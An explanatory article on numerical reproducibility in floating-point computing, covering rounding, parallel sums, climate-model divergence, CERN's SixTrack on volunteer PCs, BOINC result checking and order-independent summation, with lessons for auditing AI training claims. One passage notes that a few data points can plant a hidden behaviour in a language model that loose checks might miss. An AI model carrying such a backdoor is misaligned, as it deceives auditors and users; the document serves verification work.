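# Numerical reproducibility in climate modelling and high-performance computing, and its lessons for checking AI computations

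## Why correct computers give different answers

Numerical reproducibility is the degree to which a computation gives the same numbers when someone runs it again, perhaps on another machine. Two computers running the same program on the same input often give different results when they calculate with fractional numbers, even if neither has a fault. Whole-number calculations do not have this problem, but most of science and nearly all of artificial intelligence use fractional numbers. If researchers move a climate model from one supercomputer to another, its storms will usually fall on different days after some simulated months.

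Climate modellers, particle physicists and supercomputer operators have dealt with this problem for decades. They have found ways to make two machines agree to the last digit, and other ways to judge whether a disagreement matters. The problem now also affects efforts to check claims about AI. If a company says it trained a model with a certain program on certain data, an outsider could check by rerunning part of the computation and comparing the numbers. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, released a language model meant for this kind of audit, and they needed a special library of arithmetic operations to make the comparison meaningful.

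### Floating-point numbers and rounding

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which is scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) defines a floating-point number as one of the form M × β^(e−p+1), where β is the base (2 on nearly all machines), p is the precision, M is a whole number of at most p digits and e is the exponent. Because p is fixed, representable numbers lie further apart as they get larger, and in base 2 the gap between neighbours doubles at every power of two.

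That gap, called the unit in the last place or ulp, is the smallest possible difference between two results. In the 64-bit format common in scientific work, p is 53 and the gap just above 1 is about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. In the 32-bit format, p is 24 and the gap is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format for training neural networks, p is only 8, so the gap is 1/128 just above 1 and 4 near 1000.

The sum or product of two floating-point numbers usually falls between two other floating-point numbers, so the machine has to round it to one of them. Early manufacturers each did this in their own way. In 1985 the IEEE 754 standard introduced a single rule, correct rounding, which requires the machine to return what it would get by computing the exact result and then rounding it, normally to the nearest floating-point number. Only one answer is therefore permitted. The rule covers addition, subtraction,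 multiplication, division and square roots, and according to *Randompack* (2026), which describes a library for random numbers, it holds on Intel, AMD, ARM and RISC-V processors. A single addition therefore gives the same result on all of them, but results can differ once a calculation has more than one addition.

A decimal machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1000 + 4 + 4, depending on the order of addition. If it adds 1000 and 4 first, the exact sum is 1004, which needs four digits, so it stores the nearest number it can, 1000. Adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets exactly 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008 rounds to 1010. Every step is rounded correctly, but the two totals differ by one ulp at that size, and neither is the true sum of 1008.

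In rounded arithmetic, addition is non-associative, meaning that (a+b)+c can differ from a+(b+c). Only the grouping matters, since a+b and b+a always give the same bits, as Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*.

### Where the differences come from

The most common cause is the way parallel machines add. To sum a million numbers, a supercomputer divides them among its processors, each of which adds its own share, and then combines the partial sums in an operation called a reduction. Changing the number of processors therefore changes how the numbers are grouped. *Cost of Floating-Point Reproducibility* (Demmel, Nguyen and Ahrens, 2015) lists other factors that affect the grouping, including the number of cores in each node, how many numbers a core handles at once and the order of the data. Yang and colleagues describe how a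 graphics processor (GPU) groups a sum at three levels. Each thread adds the numbers it holds, a bundle of threads combines its partial sums, and then the bundles combine theirs. Changing the layout at any level can change the result.

The order in which numbers are added sometimes depends on timing. *Replicability of the EC-Earth3 Earth system model* (Massonnet, Ménégoz and colleagues, 2020) describes programs in which one process collects partial results from all the others and adds them as they arrive. Because network delays vary, the same program can give different totals on the same machine.

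How much damage this does depends on the numbers. Demmel and colleagues added a million random numbers between 0 and 1 in the ordinary way and found a relative error of 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, which nobody would notice. Then they added a million values of a sine wave over one full period, where the positive half cancels the negative half almost perfectly. The relative error was 1.0, as large as the answer itself. When large numbers cancel, what remains is mostly accumulated rounding, and a different order of addition would leave a different remainder. (Algorithms exist that return the same sum in any order, at a price in speed.)

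A compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, may also rearrange the arithmetic to make it faster, especially under options with names like "fast math". Jiang, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *BMOA*, give the example of a sum of numbers of very different sizes that came to 61 in strict order and 992 when the compiler reordered it. Large climate models are prone to such differences because their users typically take the compiler options from a configuration file written for each machine. Massonnet and colleagues note that two sites may run the same source code under different options because their files differ.

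A subtler cause is the fused multiply-add (FMA), a processor instruction that computes a×b+c with one rounding instead of two. NVIDIA's 2011 white paper *Floating Point and IEEE 754 Compliance for NVIDIA GPUs* gives a decimal example. Suppose a machine keeps five significant digits and computes x² − 1 for x = 1.0008. The exact square is 1.00160064. The fused instruction keeps all those digits until it has subtracted 1, then rounds the result to 0.0016006. Separate instructions round the square to 1.0016 before subtracting, which gives 0.0016. In 32-bit binary arithmetic, the same effect can produce a tiny positive number on one machine and exactly zero on another. If a program then tests whether the result is zero, it will take a different path on each machine.

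Both results comply with the standard. The source code seldom specifies which one the programmer wants, so the compiler chooses. *NORI* (Zier, Pakmor and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a code that simulates dark matter, reports that compilers fuse different operations on ordinary processors than on GPUs, and that the pattern changes between compiler versions.

Elementary functions, such as exponentials, logarithms and sines, are another source of differences. IEEE 754 requires correct rounding for basic arithmetic but only recommends it for these functions, because of a difficulty known as the table maker's dilemma. The exact value of exp(x) can lie so close to the midpoint between two floating-point numbers that even a calculation with many extra digits does not settle which is nearer. Most libraries accept a small error instead. Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025) measured that error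 in thirteen libraries in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*. They could try every possible input for 32-bit functions of one variable. The largest error for the exponential ranged from 0.5 ulp in the LLVM library, which is as good as rounding allows, to 1.94 ulp in NVIDIA's. The largest error for the cube root in any library was 3.56 ulp.

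Two well-made libraries can return different numbers for the same input. Gladman and colleagues add that even one compiled program can give different results on Intel and AMD processors, because the two companies built certain approximate instructions differently, such as the one for reciprocal square roots. Correctly rounded functions would remove this cause, and according to *RLibm-MultiRound* (2025), a working group has discussed requiring them in the revision of IEEE 754 due in 2029.

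Machines also differ in the precision they use. An older family of Intel instructions, x87, works with 80 bits inside the processor and rounds to 64 or 32 only when a value moves to memory. NVIDIA warns that a result can then depend on whether the compiler kept an intermediate value in the processor. Donaghy and colleagues found that Apple's GPUs turn extremely small numbers into zero, while ordinary processors and NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default. Less is certain about the special matrix units for machine learning. Boldo and colleagues complain that manufacturers often fail to document how these units round, so researchers have to work it out with specially designed test numbers.

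Random number generation also causes differences, independently of rounding. Many simulations and, in practice, all neural network training use random numbers, and the same seed produces a different sequence on each of an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. A comparison between runs on these different devices therefore fails immediately and completely.

With enough effort, programmers can remove all these sources of difference. Zier and colleagues fixed the order of every sum, stopped the compiler from fusing or rearranging operations, and wrote out each FMA explicitly. They avoided library functions, computing cube roots with a fixed number of basic arithmetic steps, and derived each random number from the identity of the particles and the time step. Their results then matched bit for bit across runs on CPUs and GPUs, with varying numbers of each. But their code was new,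 fairly small and written with this goal in mind, whereas Earth system models often have several million lines and call libraries that other people wrote and compiled.

Making results reproducible also slows computation. Yang and colleagues cite a loss of about 20% in the speed of matrix multiplication when programmers fix the order of addition on GPUs, and a warning from Intel that restricting its mathematical library to one set of instructions can more than halve the library's speed. The IEEE 754 standard does not guarantee reproducibility on its own. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) quotes this sentence from the standard: "Reproducible results require cooperation from language standards, language processors, and users."

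### How chaos enlarges a last-digit difference

In many calculations, a discrepancy in the sixteenth digit stays harmlessly small, but in a simulation of the atmosphere it grows. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that the motion of the atmosphere is highly sensitive to its starting conditions, so two simulations that begin almost identically drift apart until they are no more alike than two arbitrary days of the same season. The error doubles every two to three days, according to Massonnet and colleagues.

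If two runs start with a difference δ that doubles every T days, the difference after t days is δ × 2^(t/T). In the 64-bit format one ulp is about 2⁻⁵² of the number's size, so a one-ulp difference takes 52 doublings to become as large as the number itself. At two to three days per doubling, that is 104 to 156 days. In the 32-bit format it takes 23 doublings, or 46 to 69 days. These figures are rough and probably too long, since errors in small-scale weather such as thunderstorms grow faster than errors in large weather systems. Climate simulations cover decades or centuries, so a single different rounding on the first day changes the weather everywhere on the globe long before the simulation ends.

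Two runs with different weather can still have the same climate. The average temperature of a region, or the number of storms in a typical winter, can be the same in both, just as two long series of rolls of the same die have nearly the same average though most individual rolls differ. Modellers can therefore tolerate the divergence, but it makes checking hard. Once the difference between the runs has stopped growing, nobody can infer the size of the cause from the size of the difference. A rounding in the last digit and a serious mistake in the treatment of clouds both lead to completely different weather in year ten. To tell them apart, modellers have to look very early, before the rounding difference has grown, or look at long-run statistics, which a mistake may shift but rounding alone should not.

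Neural networks can enlarge small differences in another way. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates according to their computed probabilities. When two candidates are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the text then follows from a different token. Yang and colleagues cite tests of a seven-billion-parameter model in which the experimenters varied only the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the batch size. Test accuracy changed by up to nine percentage points, and some answers differed in length by thousands of tokens. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility* (2024) also describes deep learning as sometimes extremely sensitive to the order of addition.

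### Four kinds of agreement, and accuracy

People who work on these problems use "reproducible" to mean different things. For Demmel and colleagues, a program is reproducible if it gives identical bits regardless of the computing resources available. *A novel algorithm for GPU-accelerated particle-mesh interactions implemented in the QUOKKA code* (2025), which describes an astrophysics code, requires identical bits only on the same hardware with the same number of GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues call agreement on one machine "determinism" and reserve "reproducibility" for agreement across different hardware. A claim of bitwise reproducibility, meaning results identical in every bit, is therefore of little use until the reader knows which differences in hardware or configuration it covers. "Reproducibility" and similar terms refer to at least four properties.

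| Property | What differs between the runs | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical repeated runs | Nothing: same machine, same compiled program, same number of processors | Sums that follow the order in which messages or threads happen to finish |
| Identical results on other processor counts | The division of the work | Any sum whose brackets follow that division |
| Identical results on other machines | Processor type, compiler or mathematical library | Reordering by the compiler, FMA, elementary functions, precision |
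| Statistical consistency | Possibly every bit of the output | A change big enough to move the results outside the spread of accepted runs |

Identical results from repeated runs are the easiest kind of reproducibility to get and the least informative. Massonnet and colleagues ran each of two versions of the EC-Earth climate model twice for a simulated year and got identical results from each pair of runs. Each pair used the same program on the same machine, with the same division of the globe among processors and a fixed order of messages, so the test did not show whether other machines would give the same results. Software guarantees are similarly limited. According to Yang and colleagues, Intel's mathematical library guarantees identical repeated runs only while the program, the type of instructions and the number of threads stay the same, and PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural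 networks, limits its guarantee to one release on one platform.

A program that gives the same results on different machines can still give different results when the number of processors changes. It might produce the same bits on two supercomputers when it uses 64 processors on each, but different bits on either machine when it uses 128.

New results are statistically consistent if a stated test cannot distinguish them from the spread of accepted runs, even if the bits differ. Massonnet and colleagues call this property replicability. To measure the spread, modellers run an ensemble, a set of simulations with one model that differ only in tiny changes to their starting state, which chaos then amplifies. A pass means that this test, with this many runs, found no difference in the variables it examined, and it may well miss a real but small change.

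None of the four is the same as accuracy, which is closeness to the mathematically exact result. For the sum from Jiang and colleagues, a calculation with many more digits gave 1952. The strict order of addition, which a careful programmer would impose to get the same bits everywhere, gave 61. The reordered version that broke the agreement gave 992, which is still far off but much closer. Two machines that both used the strict order would match perfectly on 61, just as two copies of a program with the same bug would match perfectly.

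For this reason some computational scientists care less about identical bits than one might expect. Participants at a 2014 workshop broadly agreed that bitwise reproducibility is often unrealistic, since machines and software keep changing (James, Wilkins-Diehr and colleagues, eds., *Standing Together for Reproducibility in Large-Scale Computing*, 2014). Doug James argued there that "turning two different cranks" may give more confidence than turning the same one twice. If two teams write separate programs for the same problem and get nearly the same answer, they have some evidence that the answer is right, which identical bits from repeated runs of one program don't provide.

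Bit-identical results make unexpected changes easy to detect. The QUOKKA developers value them because a programmer who makes a change that should not affect the results can confirm that it did not, down to the last bit. When a program is supposed to match exactly, any mismatch shows that something changed or went wrong, but without that expectation a mismatch could have almost any cause. NVIDIA rightly tells programmers that differences between CPU and GPU results are "not automatically evidence" of a mistake on the GPU. However, someone who made a mistake, or secretly ran a different program, can also dismiss the differences as harmless. Donaghy and colleagues worry especially about secret changes, because a few data points can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a language model, and checks that offer only probable agreement could miss it. Two parties who get different numbers from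 what both describe as the same program therefore need a way to tell harmless rounding from an error or a changed program.

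## Exact agreement on volunteers' computers: CERN's SixTrack

Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, got bit-for-bit identical results from tens of thousands of volunteers' computers. They needed the computers to design the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a ring in which magnets steer two beams of protons. The magnets are slightly imperfect, and the beams disturb each other where they cross, so a proton may drift outwards over many turns until it hits the pipe. Simulation is the only way to find out whether it will, according to *LHC@Home* (Barranco, Cai and colleagues, 2017).

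CERN's program for this, SixTrack, typically follows 60 protons at a time for up to a million turns, with about 10,000 steps in each turn. Each step takes from ten to a few hundred floating-point operations, so a full run needs at least 10¹¹ operations per proton to simulate only about 90 seconds of real beam. The physicists want to know the dynamic aperture, the region within which protons stay stable, and they have to map it for many angles, beam settings and random sets of magnet errors. *Large Scale Beam-Beam Simulations for the CERN LHC Using Distributed Computing* (Herr, McIntosh and colleagues, 2006) estimated that one study of the crossing beams required about 600,000 jobs of ten hours each. CERN did not have that much computing power to spare for accelerator design.

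The jobs are independent and need little data, so they suit idle PCs. CERN began with about 5,000 of its own Windows desktops, and in 2004 it opened the work to the public as LHC@home. Within two years more than 30,000 people had signed up, with up to 60,000 machines.

A volunteer's PC may overheat or have faulty memory, and its owner may be dishonest, so projects usually send the same job to several machines and compare the results. But the protons' motion may be chaotic, in which case a last-digit difference grows as it does in a weather simulation. Two valid results can then differ as much as a valid one and an invalid one, and no tolerance will separate the two cases. In *Massive Tracking on Heterogeneous Platforms*, McIntosh, Schmidt and de Dinechin (2006) describe how they made every machine return the same bits.

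### The search for the first wrong digit

A first study of 1,500 jobs on CERN's own desktops gave an average dynamic aperture within 0.3% of the figure from CERN's Linux machines. That might have been good enough for a physicist who wanted only the average. But when the team compared duplicate runs, they found a pair of protons whose separation came out differently on Windows 2000 and Windows XP.

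McIntosh's slides for *Massive Tracking on Heterogeneous Platforms* trace the difference to one number, 3.756403155274550 × 10⁻⁹, in a file of magnet errors. Each machine had to convert the number from decimal to binary, and the result on Windows 2000 differed by one ulp from the result on Windows XP and Linux. McIntosh then ran 600 jobs on both versions of Windows. On Windows 2000, 1,115 of the nearly 60 million input numbers, or about one in 50,000, were one ulp too large. They were spread over 505 of the 600 input files, so about five jobs in six started from slightly different magnet data.

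An old Compaq compiler was responsible. The team replaced it with the Windows version of the Lahey-Fujitsu compiler that they already used on Linux, and the two systems seemed to agree. (Writing the inputs with more decimal digits would also have worked, according to McIntosh's own notes on the episode.)

Then they simulated crossing beams for a million turns, and a few jobs per thousand again gave different results. This time the results depended on the processor, with 64-bit chips from Intel and AMD agreeing with each other but not with 32-bit Intel chips. Herr and colleagues report that this happened even when the machines ran the same compiled file.

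McIntosh and colleagues checked that both runs began from identical conditions and looked for the first turn in which they differed. They then narrowed the difference down to a step in that turn, a statement in that step, and finally a single operation, an exponential. They had to compare the numbers in binary to catch a difference as small as one ulp. A test program of a few lines reproduced the disagreement when given the same input. They traced a similar difference to a logarithm. Most systems computed these functions using instructions built into the processor, and processors differed in how they carried out those instructions.

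The team considered giving up at this point and restricting each study to either 32-bit or 64-bit machines. But both kinds would be around for years, and the team wanted to use whichever was free.

### The table maker's dilemma

IEEE 754 does not require correctly rounded exponentials and logarithms because of the table maker's dilemma, which is easiest to see in decimal. Suppose someone is compiling a table with three decimals, and a calculation gives 1.23450 with a possible error of 0.00001. The entry should be 1.235 if the exact value is 1.234501, and 1.234 if it is 1.234499. The table maker has to compute more digits to decide, and the next few may not be enough.

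McIntosh and colleagues give an example for the exponential function in 64-bit arithmetic. When x = 2⁻⁵² − 2⁻¹⁰⁵, its exponential is less than the floating-point number 1 + 2⁻⁵², but by less than 2⁻¹⁵⁷. A calculation in quadruple precision, with 113 binary digits instead of 53, cannot resolve so small a gap and may return 1 + 2⁻⁵² itself. A program that is supposed to round down would then give 1 + 2⁻⁵² when the correct answer is 1.

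They present the example as a hard case for rounding to the nearest number as well, the rule SixTrack uses. That is a slip, since all three quadruple-precision values they list round to the correct result, 1 + 2⁻⁵². McIntosh's slides also contain an input that is hard to round to nearest, x ≈ 7.541752774995959 × 10⁻¹⁰. Its exponential is almost exactly 1 + 6,793,007 × 2⁻⁵³. Floating-point numbers just above 1 exceed 1 by even multiples of 2⁻⁵³, and 6,793,007 is odd, so the exponential lies almost exactly halfway between two of them.

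Several libraries solve the problem by raising the working precision until the rounding is certain. For the exponential and the logarithm in 64-bit arithmetic, mathematicians have found the inputs that are hardest to round over the whole range, so library developers can know how many digits will always be enough (Brisebarre, Lauter and colleagues, 2025, *Correct Rounding of Elementary Functions in IEEE754 Formats*).

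SixTrack did not need such accurate exponentials, and McIntosh and colleagues admit that correct rounding may look like an extreme solution for people who only want their machines to agree. It is attractive because there is only one correctly rounded answer. IBM, Sun and a group at the École normale supérieure in Lyon had each written a correctly rounding library, and all of them had to agree to the last bit, although they used different methods. Two people who will not run each other's code can still get matching results this way, because they are both working to a mathematical definition instead of treating someone's program as the reference.

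### What it took to get identical results

The team chose the Lyon library, crlibm, whose developers had proved that it rounds correctly. To test it, they computed a million exponentials of numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 on three types of processor and counted the results that differed, all of them by one ulp.

| Processors compared | Linux library | Lahey-Fujitsu library | crlibm |
|---|---|---|---|
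| 32-bit Intel and 64-bit Intel | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 32-bit Intel and 64-bit AMD | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 64-bit Intel and 64-bit AMD | 2 | 4 | 0 |

At these rates, a tester who tried ten thousand inputs would probably have found no differences. With crlibm, the team found none even when they compiled the test program with five compilers.

The average exponential took 18% longer with crlibm than with the ordinary Linux library. The slowest took more than seven times as long as the ordinary library's slowest, because a few inputs need much more precision. (*Le projet CORE-MATH*, a set of slides on a successor to crlibm, reports that the slowest exponential in a 2006 version took only 6.6 times as long as the average, against 6,500 times for IBM's library.) SixTrack does much besides computing exponentials, and McIntosh found that the whole program ran at most 10% slower.

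Besides using correctly rounded functions, the team had to keep to one compiler and one optimisation level, since another compiler might reorder the arithmetic. They switched off the 80-bit extended precision of Intel's older instructions, as crlibm requires. The ordinary Linux library is less accurate with this setting, misrounding 134,623 of the million exponentials, compared with 304 before. The team also told the compiler to generate code for any Pentium, so that it would not use newer instructions that only some machines had. Finally, they linked the program statically, packing the library functions into the file they sent out so that a volunteer's PC could not substitute its own.

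At the time, crlibm lacked three functions that SixTrack needed, so McIntosh wrote them in terms of the arctangent. Their results were not necessarily correctly rounded, but they were bit-for-bit identical on every machine because each machine carried out the same sequence of exactly specified operations.

All the numerical differences in the team's tests then disappeared. The team restarted a large study and ran every job at least twice. The only mismatches came from failing processors, two in desktops and one in CERN's computing centre (the slides count three desktops). After more than a million jobs, McIntosh and colleagues were confident, "although we cannot prove it", that any remaining difference came from a hardware failure or an overclocked processor, one run faster than its rated speed. *Results discrepancies*, a post on the project's message board, reports five mismatches in a later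 rerun of tens of thousands of cases, so the agreement was very good but perhaps not perfect.

SixTrack is no longer restricted to one compiler. Fortran lets a compiler choose the order of operations wherever parentheses do not fix it, so SixTrack's developers added parentheses. According to Barranco and colleagues, several compilers now produce identical results at any optimisation level that respects the language standard. The program runs on Windows, Linux and macOS, and on Intel, ARM and PowerPC processors. An automatic test suite checks for differences down to the last bit.

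### Checking by quorum

LHC@home uses BOINC, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, that distributes scientific jobs to volunteers' computers and collects the results. In 2006 the server sent each SixTrack job to at least three machines and accepted a result only when two copies were identical (the required number of matching copies is called a quorum). The server rejected less than 3% of results, and McIntosh and colleagues attributed the rejections to failing computers, transmission problems and other corrupted data.

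By 2017 the server initially sent out two copies and sent more if their results disagreed, up to five attempts. In one week of that year it rejected 1,966 results and accepted 528,490, a rejection rate of 0.37%. Barranco and colleagues were considering whether less duplication would be enough.

McIntosh also used mismatches to find faulty machines. In 2017 a volunteer noticed that the server was comparing a Windows result with a Linux one and that the comparison was inconclusive, and Weber (2017), in *SixTrack*, asked whether the server should be making such comparisons. McIntosh replied that SixTrack gave the same bits on both systems, and he looked at the machines. One of them had returned 53 invalid results and 14 valid ones. The job normally ran for about four hours, but the invalid run had ended after 20 seconds. McIntosh stopped sending the machine work and wrote to its owner, who said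 he did not overclock his hardware. Such faults can be hard to confirm. McIntosh recalled a machine in CERN's computing centre that failed on SixTrack, then passed every test, and stopped working a couple of weeks later.

The same thread revealed a flaw in the quorum check. The server accepted empty result files as valid, so if two machines returned nothing, their files matched and could be accepted over the result from a third machine that had done the work. A server therefore has to check that results are plausible as well as that they match. SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, did so and distrusted any computer that returned values outside the possible range, according to *SETI@home* (2025).

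### Comparing only similar machines

BOINC's *Job replication* (2026) refers other projects to McIntosh's method but warns that it is difficult and generally slows a program down. If small differences stay small, a project can instead accept results that agree within a tolerance, as SETI@home did. Small differences seldom stay small in physical simulations, including the climate models that climateprediction.net sends to volunteers.

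For these programs BOINC offers homogeneous redundancy. The server sorts computers into classes whose members should produce identical bits. Once one machine has received a job, the server sends further copies only to machines of the same class, so it can again require an exact match. Early versions grouped machines by operating system and processor manufacturer. The current software has a coarse scheme with about 15 classes and a fine one with about 80. One project turned the feature on in 2014 after its administrator found that correct results from Windows machines differed slightly from those from all other machines (valterc, 2014, *Validation problems (update)*). Two classes were enough to fix the problem.

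This takes far less work than CERN's approach, since nobody has to rewrite the program. But somebody has to know which machines are equivalent, and that depends on the program, the compiler and the libraries as well as the processor. BOINC's *Homogeneous Redundancy* (2026) says that its own list no longer reflects current processor models. Jobs can also pile up waiting for machines of the right class. More seriously, a design fault common to a whole class would go unnoticed, because every copy of the job would have the same error. Anyone checking a result also needs the same kind of machine as the person who produced it. SixTrack's users can check an Intel result on an AMD processor, which is more convenient and provides better evidence.

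### Faked results and collusion

Volunteers earn credit, a score for the amount of computing they have done, and individuals and teams compete for it. *SETI@home* lists hacking by volunteers who wanted credit for jobs they had not done as one cause of wrong results, but gives no figures for how common this was. According to BOINC's documentation, a volunteer may also take a project's program apart to defeat its internal checks.

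A quorum stops most cheating, because an invented result will not match one from an honest volunteer and so earns no credit. But some jobs have a predictable answer. Most large numbers are not prime, so in a search for primes a cheat could answer "not prime" every time and usually be right. In *BOINC*, Anderson (2019) recommends that such programs also return intermediate values, which nobody can guess without doing the calculation.

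Running every job twice wastes half the computing power. BOINC can check a machine less often once it has returned enough matching results in a row, while still duplicating some of its jobs at random. If the server duplicates a fraction p of the jobs and the volunteer cannot tell which, someone who fakes k results goes undetected with probability (1 − p)^k. With one job in twenty duplicated, a volunteer who fakes a hundred results has a 0.6% chance of going undetected. Before it catches the volunteer, the server will have accepted some of the fakes, which matters little in a study of thousands of jobs but a great deal if one wrong result is enough to do harm.

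Collusion is harder to deal with, because the server will accept a false answer if two volunteers agree on it and both receive copies of the same job. Szajda, Lawson and Owen, in *Toward an Optimal Redundancy Strategy for Distributed Computations*, call this a significant disadvantage of redundancy and propose a way of distributing copies that makes collusion harder while using fewer resources. If colluders own a fraction f of the machines, and the server assigns three copies at random and accepts any result that two copies share, the colluders hold at least two of the three copies with probability 3f² − 2f³. They would succeed in about three jobs out of 10,000 with 1% of the machines, almost three out of 100 with 10%, and half the jobs with half the machines.

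BOINC never sends two copies of a job to the same volunteer. *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013) describes the same precaution in a project that treats everything except its own servers as unreliable, "even maliciously so". The rule works only if separate accounts belong to separate people, but Anderson describes the computers as anonymous. The protection therefore depends on a server that everyone trusts to assign the jobs and a large crowd of participants who mostly have no reason to lie, and states that distrust each other may have neither.

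### Correct rounding since crlibm

Correctly rounded functions were a specialist product in 2006 but are becoming common. The CORE-MATH project provides nearly all the functions in C23, the current standard for the C programming language, in both 32-bit and 64-bit precision, and other libraries can adopt its code. Zimmermann (2025) reports in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions* that GNU libc, the usual C library on Linux, had 31 correctly rounded 32-bit functions by September 2025. In August 2026 he reported more in GNU libc and in LLVM's library. Intel's library now lets programmers choose between its default logarithm, log, and a correctly rounded one, cr_log (Zimmermann, 2026, *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions*).

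The prefix comes from the C standard, which reserves names beginning with cr_ for correctly rounded functions, as Davidson and Schultke (2026) explain in *Correctly rounded floating-point maths functions*. The standard does not require anyone to supply these functions. In *Correctly-rounded evaluation of a function*, Brisebarre, Hanrot and colleagues (2025) argue that a future floating-point standard should require at least a core set. The Rutgers Architecture and Programming Languages Lab's *RLIBM* already provides correctly rounded functions for two short formats, bfloat16 and tensorfloat32.

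Some of the mathematics is unfinished. For 64-bit sines and cosines, the hardest inputs are known only below 2048. CORE-MATH's developers are still writing proofs for many of their 64-bit functions, and where a proof on paper is too difficult, they have to test every input. Zimmermann (2026) estimates in *proof of CORE-MATH sinh* that testing one function on every input between two neighbouring powers of two takes about 6,000 hours.

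An easier way to get the same bits is to use the same imperfect function on every machine. The random number library *Randompack* takes its logarithms and exponentials from a single open library, OpenLibm, and forbids the compiler to fuse multiplications with additions. Its results are bit-identical on Apple, Windows and Linux systems with four different compilers, even though OpenLibm does not guarantee correct rounding. McIntosh used the same method for his three missing functions. It works as long as everyone uses the same code and compiles it with the right options.

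By default, Randompack uses a faster library for some distributions and tolerates differences of a few ulps in their results. A stricter setting removes these differences, but it makes five kinds of random number two to four times slower to generate and most of the others a few percent slower. That setting still does not cover the multivariate normal distribution, which depends on matrix calculations with long sums. SixTrack's developers did not have to handle sums divided among many processors, because each job fits on a single PC.

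## Sums that do not depend on order: ReproBLAS, ExBLAS and NVIDIA's CUB

Most large scientific programs, unlike SixTrack, divide their sums among many processors. Correctly rounded functions do not make such sums reproducible, because the total still depends on how the machine groups the numbers. Programmers can either make every machine add in the same order or use a method whose result does not depend on the order.

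### Fixing the order

The simplest way to fix the order is to have one processor add everything from first to last, but Demmel and colleagues call this intolerably slow on the largest machines. *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* (Revol and Théveny, 2013) describes a faster method. The program always cuts the list into the same number of pieces, say 64, however many processors it has. It adds up each piece from left to right, working on several pieces at once if it can, and then adds the 64 partial sums in order. The total does not depend on the number of processors, but no more than 64 processors can work on the pieces at once.

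Intel's Math Kernel Library, which many scientific programs use for sums and matrix calculations, can fix the order of operations. The library normally checks which processor it is running on and picks the fastest instructions available, and different instructions group the numbers differently. A feature called Conditional Numerical Reproducibility (CNR) lets the programmer restrict the library to one set of instructions. As mentioned earlier, its guarantee also requires a single compiled program and a constant number of threads. Early versions also required data arrays to start at certain memory addresses, according to Revol and Théveny. Intel now offers a strict mode that allows the number of threads to vary, but only for three matrix routines on processors with fairly recent instructions.

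CNR can also make results match across different processors, within limits. If a programmer chooses the AVX2 instructions, every Intel processor that has them should return the same bits. A processor from another manufacturer runs a different part of the library and may return different bits. To cover both, the programmer must choose a "compatible" setting, which uses only the much older SSE2 instructions and avoids the approximate ones that Intel and its competitors implement differently.

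Estimates of the slowdown vary. Intel's warning about losing more than half the speed applies when the library has to give up newer instructions. Keeping an algorithm to one order may reduce speed by only 10 to 20%. *Reproducible and Accurate Matrix Multiplication* (Iakymchuk, Defour and colleagues, 2016) reports that CNR made large sums 85 to 93% slower and matrix multiplication three to four times slower.

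In 2024 Intel extended CNR to matrix multiplication on its own GPUs. Intel treats two GPUs as the same only if they have the same product name, and warns that results may differ between other pairs. NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, also adds in a fixed order by default and has similar limits. AMD's *rocThrust bitwise reproducibility* describes a fixed-order mode for running totals and a few related operations, which gives the same bits on every run. These features help people who rerun their own programs on their own machines, but checking a result on different hardware usually requires a sum that comes out the same in any order.

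### Binned summation

If no addition needed rounding, every order would give the same total. In *Algorithms for Efficient Reproducible Floating Point Summation*, Ahrens, Demmel and Nguyen (2020) avoid rounding in these additions by splitting each number into pieces short enough to add exactly. Revol and Théveny compare the idea to column addition at school, where pupils write the numbers under one another and add one column at a time.

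The decimal machine with three significant digits illustrates this. It got 1000 or 1010 for 1000 + 4 + 4, depending on the order. Suppose it now splits each number into hundreds and units before adding.

| Number | Hundreds | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 8 |

Both column totals fit into three digits, so the machine never rounds while adding. If one processor has the 1000 and one of the 4s, its totals are 10 hundreds and 4 units. The other processor has 4 units, so together they have 10 hundreds and 8 units. If one processor has only the 1000 and the other has both 4s, the combined totals are the same. The machine combines the columns only at the end, getting 1008, which it rounds once to 1010. Every order gives 1010, which is the closest the machine can get to the true sum.

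Ahrens and colleagues call the columns bins and the pieces slices. The bin boundaries are the same for every sum. With 64-bit numbers, each bin is 40 binary digits wide, and 52 bins cover nearly the whole range of the format. Keeping a total for every bin would be slow, so by default the algorithm keeps totals for only three neighbouring bins, starting with the one that holds the leading digits of the largest number.

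The largest number therefore determines which bins the algorithm keeps. Suppose the decimal machine has room for two bins, and the list now includes 50,000. The machine needs a bin for ten-thousands, so it keeps the bins for ten-thousands and hundreds and drops the one for units. If 50,000 comes first, the machine never records the two 4s. If it comes last, the machine discards the 8 units it has already collected. Either way, the total is 5 ten-thousands and 10 hundreds, or 51,000.

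The largest number in a list is the same in any order, and finding it involves no rounding, so all processors end up with the same bins however they share the work. They can start before the largest number has been found, because they can drop their lowest bins later. An earlier method by Demmel and Nguyen set the boundary from the largest number itself, so it had to go through the data more than once. A single pass is faster and lets a program add products as it computes them, without storing them first.

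Exact addition requires room for the total to grow. A 64-bit floating-point number holds 53 binary digits and a slice takes up 40, which leaves 13 spare. After at most 2,048 additions, the program moves the excess into a second number that counts the carries. An accumulator with three bins of two 64-bit numbers each takes up 48 bytes and can sum 2⁶⁴ numbers before it runs out of room.

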